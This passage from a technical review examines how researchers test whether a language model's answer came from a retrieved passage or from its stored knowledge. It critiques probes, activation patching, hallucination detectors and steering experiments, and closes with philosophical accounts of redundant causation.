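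The four models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. They mostly followed the statements, so the researchers dropped many of the context examples to balance the classes, which left about 2,000 prompts per model. They divided the facts into eight groups by type of relation, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. The best accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. It came from Pythia-1.4B, using the hidden state at the end of the incomplete sentence, before the model had written its answer. Accuracy varied with which context examples the researchers dropped, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points across random selections.

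As a control, they also trained probes on the first token of the prompt. Accuracy was about 50%, as expected, because the model processes text from left to right and has not yet reached the contradiction. This is only a weak check on the influence of the subject, because the first token is often just a fragment of a name. Subjects that led to memory answers appeared significantly more often in a large collection of training text than those that led to context answers, so some of the 87% may reflect how familiar the subject was to the model.

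A conflict label also depends on how the experimenter words the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models and found that rephrasing the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. A new wording could therefore change the label for the same fact from memory to context.

A more basic objection to probing conflict cases is that the output already identifies the source the model followed. The October 2026 version of *The Attribution Blind Spot* compared several ways to predict whether a model would follow a contradicting passage. Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage in 734 of 779 cases, so a method that always predicted "context" would have been right 94% of the time. The researchers therefore used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen memory case gets a higher memory score than a randomly chosen context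 case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hidden-state change along one direction | 0.859 | 0.903 |
| The same, with a direction fitted to the labels | 0.880 | 0.912 |
| Size of the hidden-state change | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Answer margin | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The hidden-state change is the difference between a run with a contradicting passage and a run with an agreeing one. The answer margin predicts the model's choice best, as expected, because it compares the probabilities of the two candidate answers. A probe would be more useful when the passage and the memory agree, because the answer is then the same whichever source the model used. Conflict prompts provide no labels for those cases, which Tighidet and colleagues list as a gap in their work.

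### Labels from a single available source

Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki to get labels without needing a conflict between sources. In each example, the answer is available from only one source, so the label does not depend on which of two answers the model chose.

They started with passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, choose up to three names from each. They then used three prompts to test whether the target model could produce each name from memory. For King Henry III, the first prompt asks who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. The second is a dialogue in which Alice can't remember the king's name and Bob is about to say it. The third is the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the name first appears. A name counts as known if the model produces it in any of the three tests. This rule makes a name the model can recall less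 likely to end up in the context group.

When a name is known, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to supply it from memory. An unknown name stays in the passage, and GPT-4o mini removes a different name so that both groups contain edited text. Each prompt ends with an incomplete sentence that leads up to the name, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". The researchers save the model's hidden states at the first token it generates and at the last token of the name.

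The simplest probe used only the model's final layer. The main one blended all the layers:

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and α_ℓ is that layer's weight. The layer weights add up to 1, and the probe learns them together with w and b. At the first generated token, the weights peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen.

Scores in the table are macro-F1 unless marked as accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a probe can't do well by always predicting the more common one.

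| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AttriWiki examples | 27,244 | 26,853 | 24,336 |
| Better of two text-only classifiers | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Final layer, first generated token | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Blended layers, first generated token | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Blended layers, last token of the name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| SQuAD (accuracy) | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
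| WebQuestions (accuracy) | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Conflict prompts | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.793 |
| Conflict prompts, earlier probe | 0.640 | 0.745 | 0.757 |

The text-only classifiers, trained on the passages without the hidden states, did somewhat better than chance because the groups differed slightly in vocabulary. Words such as "countries" were more common in the memory group, and words such as "towns" were more common in the context group. The probes did far better, so these differences cannot explain most of their success. The training and test examples came from different Wikipedia articles.

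The last four rows are for the blended probe at the first generated token, except where they mention the earlier probe, which Tighidet and colleagues designed. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each model, Brink and colleagues kept only the questions it could not answer without the passage, so the expected label was always context. WebQuestions has no passages, so the expected label was always memory.

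The result on conflict prompts is the most impressive, because the AttriWiki probe was trained without any such prompts and still beat a probe trained on them. It did worse than the earlier probe on questions about companies and their products, scoring 0.633 on Qwen compared with 0.762. AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns which product, so a user can't assume that a probe will work on topics missing from its training data.

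### What else separates the two groups

The source is not the only difference between AttriWiki's two groups.

| | Name in the prompt | Name not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the name** | No training examples | Memory group |
| **Model does not know the name** | Context group | No training examples |

A probe could label both groups correctly just by detecting whether the name is stored in the model's weights, or whether it is in the prompt. This is hard to avoid in any design that allows only one source, because an answer is certain to come from the passage only if the passage contains it and the weights don't.

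A simple program could probably label most of AttriWiki correctly by checking whether the model's answer appears in the passage. The text-only classifiers do not test this, because they never received the model's answers. The hidden states may well encode whether the answer appears in the passage. When the model processes the first token of its answer, it can match that token against the prompt, and by the last token of the name, it can match the whole name. The higher scores at the last token fit this explanation, though they could also arise because the hidden state contains more information about the name by then. Brink and colleagues suggest that the later position may make the probe depend on the particular name.

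They ran three controls using SQuAD.

| Control | Model knows the answer | Answer in the passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | Yes | No | 92% labelled memory |
| Original passage | Yes | Yes | 87.1% labelled context |
| Unrelated passage containing the answer | Presumably | Yes | Linear probe 72.4% correct, nonlinear probe 54.1% |

The random passages show that the probe does not simply answer "context" whenever the prompt contains a passage. The original passages show that it detects more than whether the model knows the answer, since otherwise it would have labelled these answers as memory. The conflict prompts are further evidence of this, because the probe distinguished the two labels fairly well even though the models had an answer from memory to every question.

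Neither control rules out a probe that only detects whether the answer is in the prompt. Such a probe would label answers given with random passages as memory and answers given with the original passages as context, much as the real one did. It would also do well on SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, and on WebQuestions, where there is no passage. Even the conflict prompts offer the same cue, because the statement contains the context answer but not the memory answer.

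Only the third control tests whether a probe detects the answer's source or just the presence of its words in the passage. The researchers used unrelated passages that happened to contain the exact words of the answer, so a probe that detected only those words would label the answers as context. They report results only for Llama-3.1-8B. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%, which suggests that the presence of the words accounts for part of what it detects but not all. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was barely better than guessing, although it had slightly outperformed the linear one on AttriWiki. A higher score on AttriWiki therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is better at identifying the source.

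The 72.4% is a rough figure for two reasons. Brink and colleagues did not check that the passages were unrelated to the questions. The model may also have copied an answer such as "Henry III" from an irrelevant passage. In that case, some of the probe's predictions counted as mistakes were correct.

The probe's labels also predicted wrong answers. When models knew the answer but were given an irrelevant passage, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong. When models needed the passage, answers attributed to memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong. This makes the labels useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that they identify the source. A name copied from an irrelevant passage is usually wrong, and so is a name that doesn't appear in a passage containing the correct answer. A probe that only detected whether the model's answer appeared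 in the prompt would therefore predict errors in both cases.

### What the 87.1% can mean

The 87.1% is the share of answers that the probe labelled as context. Brink and colleagues conclude from it that models overwhelmingly use the passage when either source would be enough. That could be true, but to estimate how many answers came from the passage, we need to know how often the probe is wrong on this kind of question.

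Suppose for the moment that each answer came from exactly one source. Let t be the share that came from the passage, s the share of those that the probe labels correctly, and f the share of recalled answers that it wrongly labels as context. Then

0.871 = t × s + (1 − t) × f,

so

t = (0.871 − f) / (s − f).

If s is 0.98, close to Llama's accuracy on SQuAD, the estimate depends on f as follows.

| Recalled answers wrongly labelled as context (f) | Answers that came from the passage (t) |
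|---|---|
| 8%, as with random passages | 88% |
| 27.6%, as with unrelated passages containing the answer | 85% |
| 85%, an invented figure | 16% |

The first two rows support the researchers' conclusion, but their error rates come from passages that don't answer the question. The probe's error rate could be much higher on passages that do, because they contain both the answer and the facts the question asks about. If the probe labelled almost everything as context when such a passage was present, the models could have mostly answered from memory and still produced the 87.1% figure.

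Measuring f directly would require a set of answers that a model is known to have recalled from its weights while a correct passage was in its input. Nobody has a way to collect such a set, because identifying those answers is what the probe is for. A larger question is whether any other method can settle cases where the passage and the model's memory agree. That question also applies to Computational Reality Monitoring, which compares a model's hidden states with and without the passage.

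The assumption of a single source is also doubtful. A model may have drawn on both the documents and its weights, but the probe has only two labels. A probability of 0.6 for memory means that the hidden state was somewhat more like those in the memory group, not that the weights supplied 60% of the answer.

Of the four invented answers, A resembles AttriWiki's context group, because the fact was not in the model's weights and the passage stated it. C resembles the memory group. In B, the fact was in both the weights and the passage, a combination that never occurs in the training data. In D, the word "Canberra" is not in the passage, so the probe would probably label the answer as memory, although its source is mixed.

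AttriWiki's memory group probably contains some mixed answers of this kind. The passage about the Battle of Evesham still describes the king after GPT-4o mini removes his name, and that description may help the model recall the name. One of the three knowledge tests also supplies the text leading up to the name, so a name can count as known when the model recalls it only with help from the passage.

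### Longer answers, other models and access

Every test of the AttriWiki probe used a short factual answer. Brink and colleagues report that the method struggles with more natural text in which no particular name gives the answer. They suggest combining the hidden states of several tokens, but have not tested this. They also have not tested the probe on legal documents, dialogue, noisy web pages or languages other than English.

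In long responses, a model may also repeat a name it has already written. The second mention then matches earlier text, wherever the first came from. If the probe partly detects such matches, it could label the first mention as memory and the second as context, even though both express the same recalled fact.

Each language model also needs its own probe, and an update to the model may require new training data because it may change the model's knowledge of names. Adding Qwen2.5-7B cost only $2.33 in GPT-4o mini fees, partly because the researchers could reuse work from the other two models. Testing a model's knowledge took up to seven hours on one graphics processor, saving the hidden states took up to three, and training the linear probe took less than a minute. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation because the language model produces the hidden states anyway, whereas ContextCite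 needs 32 extra runs for each response.

The experimenter also needs access to the hidden states. Anyone can get them from a model with open weights, but companies that offer a model only through an online service normally don't provide them. Such a company could train a probe on its own model, but outsiders couldn't check the labels.

The three models in AttriWiki have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Brink and colleagues took their passages from Wikipedia because models of this size have memorized only part of it, so there are plenty of names they don't know to use in the context group. There would be far fewer for a model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which could supply nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, even those from little-viewed pages, when given the text leading up to them. One of AttriWiki's knowledge tests works in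 much the same way. An experimenter would have to fill the context group with very obscure or very recent names, which would make the two groups differ even more in ways unrelated to the source.

Two other sets of experiments from 2026 use hidden states, but neither repeats AttriWiki on larger models. The May version of *The Attribution Blind Spot* labels documents by whether they were in the model's training data, not by the source of an answer. The conflict experiments in the October version use models about the same size as AttriWiki's.

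## Which parts of the model carry each source, and does changing them change the answer?

A probe can find a pattern in the hidden states that correlates with one source, but the model may not use that pattern to produce its answer. To test whether it does, researchers change part of the computation while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

### What the parts do

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads and then a feed-forward layer read a token's hidden state and add their outputs to it:

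new hidden state = old hidden state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. Some, called copying heads, mainly raise the logits of the tokens they attend to. If a passage names Canberra as the capital of Australia, a copying head could attend to "Canberra" and make that word more likely in the answer.

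A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It compares the hidden state x with many patterns kᵢ and adds up the output vectors vᵢ that go with them:

FFN(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Each neuron has its own kᵢ and vᵢ, and the function f sets how strongly the neuron responds to a match. Training sets both vectors, so the layer can raise the logit of "Canberra" when the hidden state is about Australia's capital.

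Answers from the passages and answers from the weights both depend on attention. Copying heads are commonly thought to carry facts from the passages, and feed-forward layers to supply facts from the weights, but a head still has to move the supplied fact to where the model writes its answer. For example, a feed-forward layer may retrieve a fact about Australia at the token "Australia", and a head then has to carry it to the end of the prompt. Showing that a head matters therefore doesn't show that the answer came from a passage.

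### Restoring one activation at a time

Activation patching copies an activation, meaning the output of some component, from one run of the model into another. Causal tracing is a version with three runs. The model first processes the normal input, then an input in which the experimenter has corrupted some of the words. In the third run, the input is still corrupted, but the experimenter restores one activation from the first. The indirect effect of that activation is

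IE = p(answer with the activation restored) − p(answer with the corrupted input).

In a made-up example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 after "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and 0.10 when the experimenter corrupts the words "Space Needle". If restoring one feed-forward output raises the probability to 0.45, that output's indirect effect is 0.35.

*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompts were incomplete sentences about 1,209 facts, with or without a passage written by GPT-4 that contained the answer exactly once. The passages supported the expected answers, so the study is closer than most work of this kind to cases where the documents and the weights agree.

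Without a passage, restoring the feed-forward outputs at the end of the subject's name had a large effect, which fits the idea that recall begins there. With a passage, the effect in Llama 2, averaged over 50 prompts, fell from 0.2 to 0.0375. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a later, shorter report of the same research, gives a roughly tenfold fall for Llama 2 and a 35-fold fall for Phi-2. Both papers conclude that the models take a "shortcut" through the passage and hardly use their memory.

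The tracing result supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but corrupted both the subject and the entire passage when there was one. Restoring a single activation repairs less of the damage when more of the input is corrupted, so the effect could have shrunk even if the model had recalled the fact as strongly as before.

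They also measured how much information attention moved to the last token of the prompt, using only the largest 5% of contributions.

| Information moved to the last token | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject, without a passage | 9.0 | 72.6 |
| From the subject, with a passage | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| From the answer in the passage | 7.1 | 20.9 |

The shift in Phi-2 is large, but in Llama 2 the subject still contributed more than half as much as before, which is hard to call minimal.

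The third test was attention knockout, which prevents one token from attending to another. With a passage in the input, blocking attention from the last token to the subject of the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Both papers report a larger drop, 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2, but they disagree about its cause. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute it to blocking attention to the answer in the passage, and Ghosh and colleagues to blocking attention to the subject when there was no passage. If Wadhwa and colleagues are right, the answer kept most of its probability even when the last token could not attend directly to the only copy of it in the input. The models may have recalled the answer from their weights or used other clues in the passage.

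Similarly, the drop of less than 5% does not show that recall contributed nothing before the subject was blocked, because the model could still copy the answer afterward. The passages presumably also named the subject, and recall could have started from that mention.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about ATLAS, a model built to work with retrieved passages. When both sources were available, ATLAS relied more on the context than on its weights. They also found signs of two separate steps, one that determines whether the context is relevant and one that prepares relevant text for copying.

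### Damaging reading more than recall

If reading and recall depend on different parts of a model, we should be able to damage one and largely spare the other. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025), Jin, Mei and colleagues tested this with the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that each attention head compares to set its attention weights. A few entries in these vectors are far larger than the rest, and they replaced the largest with an average value while the model processed its input. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent.

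| | Finding a number in a text (shortest version) | Judging a film review | Facts about cities | Facts about sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 → 2 | 95 → 2 | 100 → 76 | 91 → 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 → 9 | 95 → 11 | 99 → 88 | 95 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 → 9 | 97 → 7 | 98 → 82 | 95 → 74 |

Replacing the smallest entries instead changed almost nothing. The models therefore needed the large entries much more for reading than for recall, though replacing them also hurt recall. The film review scores raise doubt about how specific the damage was. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative would give an accuracy of about 50%, so scores of 2% to 11% suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

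### ReDeEP: one score for each source

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses the common picture to detect hallucinations, which it defines as statements that the retrieved passages contradict or do not support. The detector computes one score for how much the model uses the passages and another for how much it uses its weights.

The external context score comes from attention heads. For each token the model writes, and for each head, the method takes the 10% of passage tokens with the highest attention weights. It averages their hidden states from the last layer into a vector e and compares this with the last-layer hidden state x of the current token:

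E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and it is close to 1 if they point in nearly the same direction.

The parametric knowledge score comes from feed-forward layers. The method takes the hidden state before and after a layer and converts each into token probabilities as if it were the model's final state, a technique called the logit lens. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

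P = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

If a layer raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is about 0.19 nats. It would be the same if the layer did the opposite. The score measures how much the layer changed the prediction, and that change may have nothing to do with a stored fact.

The hallucination score of a token combines the two:

H = α ΣP − β ΣE.

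The first sum covers selected feed-forward layers, and the second covers selected copying heads. Sun and colleagues set α to 1 and chose β, the layers, and the heads by testing combinations on validation data. A response's score is the average of its token scores.

A second version works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the response, it finds the passage chunk that receives the most attention, then uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two are. Its external score is therefore partly a measure of whether the passage supports the response.

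The table gives AUCs on two datasets with accurate passages, RAGTruth and Dolly.

| | Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 0.729 | 0.711 | 0.809 | 0.721 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.818 | 0.723 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| Chunks, external score only | 0.710 | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.738 |
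| Chunks, parametric score only | 0.618 | 0.638 | 0.661 | 0.679 |

The token version barely beat the best competitor on three of the four tests and lost to it on the fourth. The chunk version did clearly better on Dolly. In all four columns, the external score was more useful than the parametric one, but combining them helped.

None of these figures measures how well ReDeEP identifies the source of an answer. A model can correctly recall "Canberra" from its weights without hallucinating if the passage agrees, and it can hallucinate by misreading a passage. The external score might also be high for the recalled "Canberra", because the word resembles the one in the passage whatever its source.

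To test whether copying heads and feed-forward layers affect truthfulness, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five feed-forward layers by ten. Truthful responses were less likely after either change than after the same change to nearby heads or layers. In another test, they boosted copying heads and weakened feed-forward layers whenever the hallucination score was high. GPT-4o judged 155 to 170 of the 450 resulting RAGTruth responses more truthful than the model's ordinary ones, and 97 to 112 less truthful.

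Changing these components therefore affects the answers, but their roles are not clearly separated. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the token version worked best with 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers, which barely narrows down where knowledge is stored. In Llama 2 7B, removing the feed-forward part of layer 16 lowered a measure of bias towards memory by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points on three datasets, but removing the feed-forward part of the first layer also lowered it by 1.8 points on one of them.

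A model can attend to the right text and still write something else, so attention alone doesn't show that an answer came from the retrieved passage. In one study, when Llama 2 7B hallucinated, the passage segment with the most attention contained information that exposed the error in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o.

### Entropy neurons

Some components may affect which source the model uses without carrying a fact themselves. Entropy neurons change how concentrated the model's output probabilities are, with only a moderate effect on token ranking. *Context Copying Modulation* examines whether these neurons suppress copying from the context. In one of its examples, the prompt claimed that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Phi-1.5 answered "English", but switched to "Japanese" after the researchers fixed each entropy neuron's activation at its average.

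They selected at most 0.2% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer of each of five models. Holding these neurons at fixed values changed the source of the answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts, though this was more than for at least 91% of random sets of neurons. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the one in the prompt, with the average for random sets in brackets.

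| | Answers that had come from memory | Answers that had matched neither source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |

The paper concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying, and the last column supports this for four of the models. But if these neurons made a model use memory over context, the effect should appear in the middle column, where only Mistral and Phi-1.5 exceeded the random sets, and Phi-1.5 only slightly. In the other three models, the evidence comes from answers that had matched neither source.

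The result also depends on the replacement value. Fixing Llama's entropy neurons at their average value changed the answer's source in 0.5% of prompts. Fixing them at an unusually high value changed it in 99.5%, possibly because this disrupted the output generally. A large effect from such an extreme change is weak evidence of what the neurons do in an ordinary run.

### A signal the model uses

A signal in the model's hidden states may predict the source of an answer, and changing the signal may change the source. Neither result shows that the model uses the signal to choose a source when nobody interferes. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) describes experiments designed to distinguish signals the model uses in this way from those that only predict the source or can be used to change it.

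The researchers varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt contains the sentence "The grass is definitely purple", while another presents the same claim as "an unverified rumor". Both end with a request for the color of grass, and the researchers check which of 12 colors has the highest logit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the false color ranked highest in 90% of the definite prompts and 14% of the rumor prompts.

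To find a signal for authority, they used prompts whose claims were true. These claims agreed with the model's memory, so the signal could not simply reflect which source had won a conflict. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the definite prompts and subtracted the average for the rumors. The result is a direction, a list of numbers describing how the hidden state tends to change as a claim becomes more authoritative.

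Steering along the direction changed how often answers followed the claim. Adding four times the difference to the rumor prompts at one layer raised the share from 14% to 76%, and subtracting three times the difference from the definite prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. But changes this large may push the hidden state well outside its usual range, so they don't show what the model does with ordinary values.

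The researchers therefore exchanged values that had occurred naturally. Let s be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let z = s · h be the position of a hidden state h along it. To give a rumor prompt the value from its definite counterpart, they computed

h′ = h_rumor + (z_definite − z_rumor) s.

Everything in the hidden state that did not lie along the direction stayed the same. They made this change at eight layers, and also made the reverse change in the definite prompts. If p is the share of answers that follow the claim, the gap closure is

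[(p_rumor after − p_rumor before) + (p_definite before − p_definite after)] / (p_definite before − p_rumor before).

Suppose a model follows 90% of definite claims and 10% of rumors, and the exchange changes these figures to 63% and 37%. The gap shrinks by about 68%, from 80 points to 26.

| | Gap closure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48–64% |
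| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25–37% |

Exchanging values along random directions closed almost none of the gap. The exchange experiment is much better evidence than steering that the unedited models use the signal, because every inserted value came from an ordinary run.

On average, though, a single change reproduced only 15% to 34% of the shift that authority causes, half the 30% to 68% that Shih and colleagues describe. Their figures are for closure, which counts the movement of both groups. If the exchange had worked completely, the definite prompts would have behaved like rumors and the rumors like definite claims, and closure would have been 200%. A closure of 68% therefore means that each group moved, on average, about a third of the way towards the other. Most of authority's effect must have come through something other than these values.

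The authority direction was also less distinctive in some models. Stricter controls used directions along which the hidden states naturally vary. In Qwen, the authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest such control, according to the paper's appendix, although one of its tables gives a ratio of 18. The ratio was only 1.2 for Llama in one comparison, and barely above 1 for OLMo.

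Adding up to three more directions per layer more than doubled the effect on new color questions. But two directions per layer found with shuffled authority labels always did at least as well as those found with the correct labels. The extra directions influenced the choice of source, but the experiment doesn't show that they carried information about authority.

### Moving the signal to another task

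If models have a general switch for choosing a source, a direction learned on one kind of question should work on others. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with questions about what objects are made of. They could take the direction from one task and the values to insert along it from another.

| Direction learned on | Values taken from | Gap closed on material questions |
|---|---|---|
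| Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Colors | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Colors | 68% |
| Materials | Colors, with the authority labels broken | 8% |

The color direction barely worked on material questions. Material directions did somewhat better on color questions, closing 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for color directions in the same experiment. But inserting values from the color task along the material direction worked well. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the values probably carried little more useful information than whether the claim sounded authoritative.

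An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction found on one convenient set of questions will work on others. The prompts used to learn the directions also differed between tasks, so the difference in subject may not be the only reason for the poor transfer.

In another test, the researchers learned a direction from facts about states and applied it to facts about countries, and the reverse. The direction still separated high from low authority almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995, but it lost nearly all its effect on the answers. Exchanging values along it at any single layer changed the share of answers that followed the claim by at most 3.8 percentage points, while switching between high and low authority changed the share by 45 to 49 points.

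This does not prove that the model ignored the signal. The test used a direction from another task, an approach that had already worked poorly between colors and materials. It also changed only one layer at a time, which had a smaller effect on color questions than exchanges at several layers. Shih and colleagues did not try exchanges at several layers with states and countries.

Changing the prompt wording gave more direct evidence that a signal can be easy to read without having much influence. Adding redundant statements to the prompts reduced the effect of authority on the answers to between 7 and 12 points, but the signal remained just as easy to read, so a classifier trained on it would have looked reliable with either wording.

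During ordinary recall, too, a signal can be readable at layers where changing it has no effect. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models which continent a country is in, without giving them any passages. In Qwen2.5-3B, a signal for the country was readable at earlier layers than those where changing it affected the knowledge that formed later. Llama had no sustained range of layers where such changes had an effect, so the result of a test at one well-chosen layer of one model may not hold for others.

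### From conflict to agreement

Research on these components has relied heavily on cases where the context conflicts with the model's memory. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used questions that contradict a model's knowledge, and *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu and colleagues, 2024) traced how the mechanisms for context and memory compete as information passes through the network.

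When the passage and the weights favor the same answer, switching off a component that decides conflicts between them may not change the output. Suppose copying heads add 3 to the logit of the answer in the passage, feed-forward layers add 2 to the logit of the answer stored in the weights, and every other token has a logit of 1 or less. If the passage names Sydney and the weights favor Canberra, the model answers "Sydney" because its logit is 3 and Canberra's is 2. Switching off the copying heads changes the answer to "Canberra". If both sources favor Canberra, its logit is 5. Switching off the copying heads lowers it to 2, which is still the highest, so the answer stays the same.

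An experimenter who looks at the contributions instead of the final answer could still misjudge the passage's share of the logit, for example by putting it at three-fifths. The feed-forward layers receive the hidden state after some of the copying heads have written to it. Their output may be different when the copied word is "Canberra" than when it is "Sydney", so the figures from the conflict case need not apply to the agreement case. Part of their contribution in the agreement case may even result from the copied word, and that part should not be counted as recall.

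Some components may matter only when the sources disagree. A claim's authority strongly affects whether a model accepts that grass is purple, but it can't change the answer much when the claim is that grass is green. Shih and colleagues learned their directions from prompts where the sources agreed, but had to test them on conflicts to see an effect. Even then, the signal reflected how believable the claim sounded, and a model can represent a passage as authoritative and still answer from its weights.

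Sun and colleagues measured their scores on truthful responses to questions that Llama 2 7B could also answer without the passages. External scores were higher and parametric scores lower than in hallucinated responses, as expected if the model took its answers from the passages. But neither this comparison nor the probe experiments included correct answers that the model had recalled from its weights with a correct passage in its input.

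## What if the documents and the model's memory would each have given the same answer?

Answer B, "Canberra", is overdetermined, because either the passage or the weights could have produced it alone. Philosophers call this redundant causation, and the distinctions they draw between kinds of it help to show what an experimenter would have to measure to find out where the answer came from.

### Why the but-for test fails

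Removal experiments rely on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses two stories in which the test gives the wrong answer. In one, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match there. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so removing just one would not have prevented the fire, and neither passes the test. In the other, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test too, although we want to say that she broke the bottle and Billy did not.

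The fire is overdetermination in the strict sense, because both causes acted. The bottle is pre-emption, because one cause acted and the other was only a backup. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines pre-emption as having two routes that might each have been enough, with only one engaged and the other prevented from operating.

Answer B could be either, and removing the passage leaves it unchanged in both cases. Leave-one-out scores fail in the same way when passages are duplicated. Calling B overdetermined in both cases uses the word in a broader sense, which has some precedent. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) applies the term whenever a theory recognizes a cause that fails the but-for test.

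The same problem affects experiments on the internal components of neural networks. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that researchers who switch off one component at a time will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient to produce the effect. Some attention heads act as backups that take over when others are switched off, which is a form of pre-emption.

Mueller also describes a case where two mechanisms favor the same output. When Pythia 70M, a very small language model, reads a list numbered 1, 2 and 3, it predicts "4". Earlier research had traced this to one mechanism that promotes the next item in any sequence and another that copies elements of earlier lists in the same text. The first is a little like answering from memory and the second a little like answering from a document, although no retrieved passage is involved.

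### Testing one source while holding the other fixed

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by allowing it to be applied under hypothetical conditions. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. The match counts as a cause for the same reason. For B, this means testing the passage with the memory switched off and testing the memory with the passage removed. The second is the ordinary closed-book test.

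Without restrictions, the method would also make Billy's throw a cause, because whether the bottle broke would have depended on his throw if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore include what happened between the throws and the bottle breaking: Suzy's rock hit it and Billy's did not. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's.

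The stricter rule gives a different result for the fire. The arsonist did drop the match, so the forest still burns if we take away the lightning. Under this rule, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

For B, the rule suggests two experiments. In the first, the experimenter records the recall route's activity with the passage in the input, then removes the passage while holding that activity fixed. In the second, the experimenter removes the memory while holding the copying route fixed. The table gives the expected results.

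| What the model originally did | Passage removed, recall held fixed | Memory removed, copying held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied only | Answer lost | Answer stays |
| Recalled only | Answer stays | Answer lost |
| Copied and recalled | Answer stays | Answer stays |

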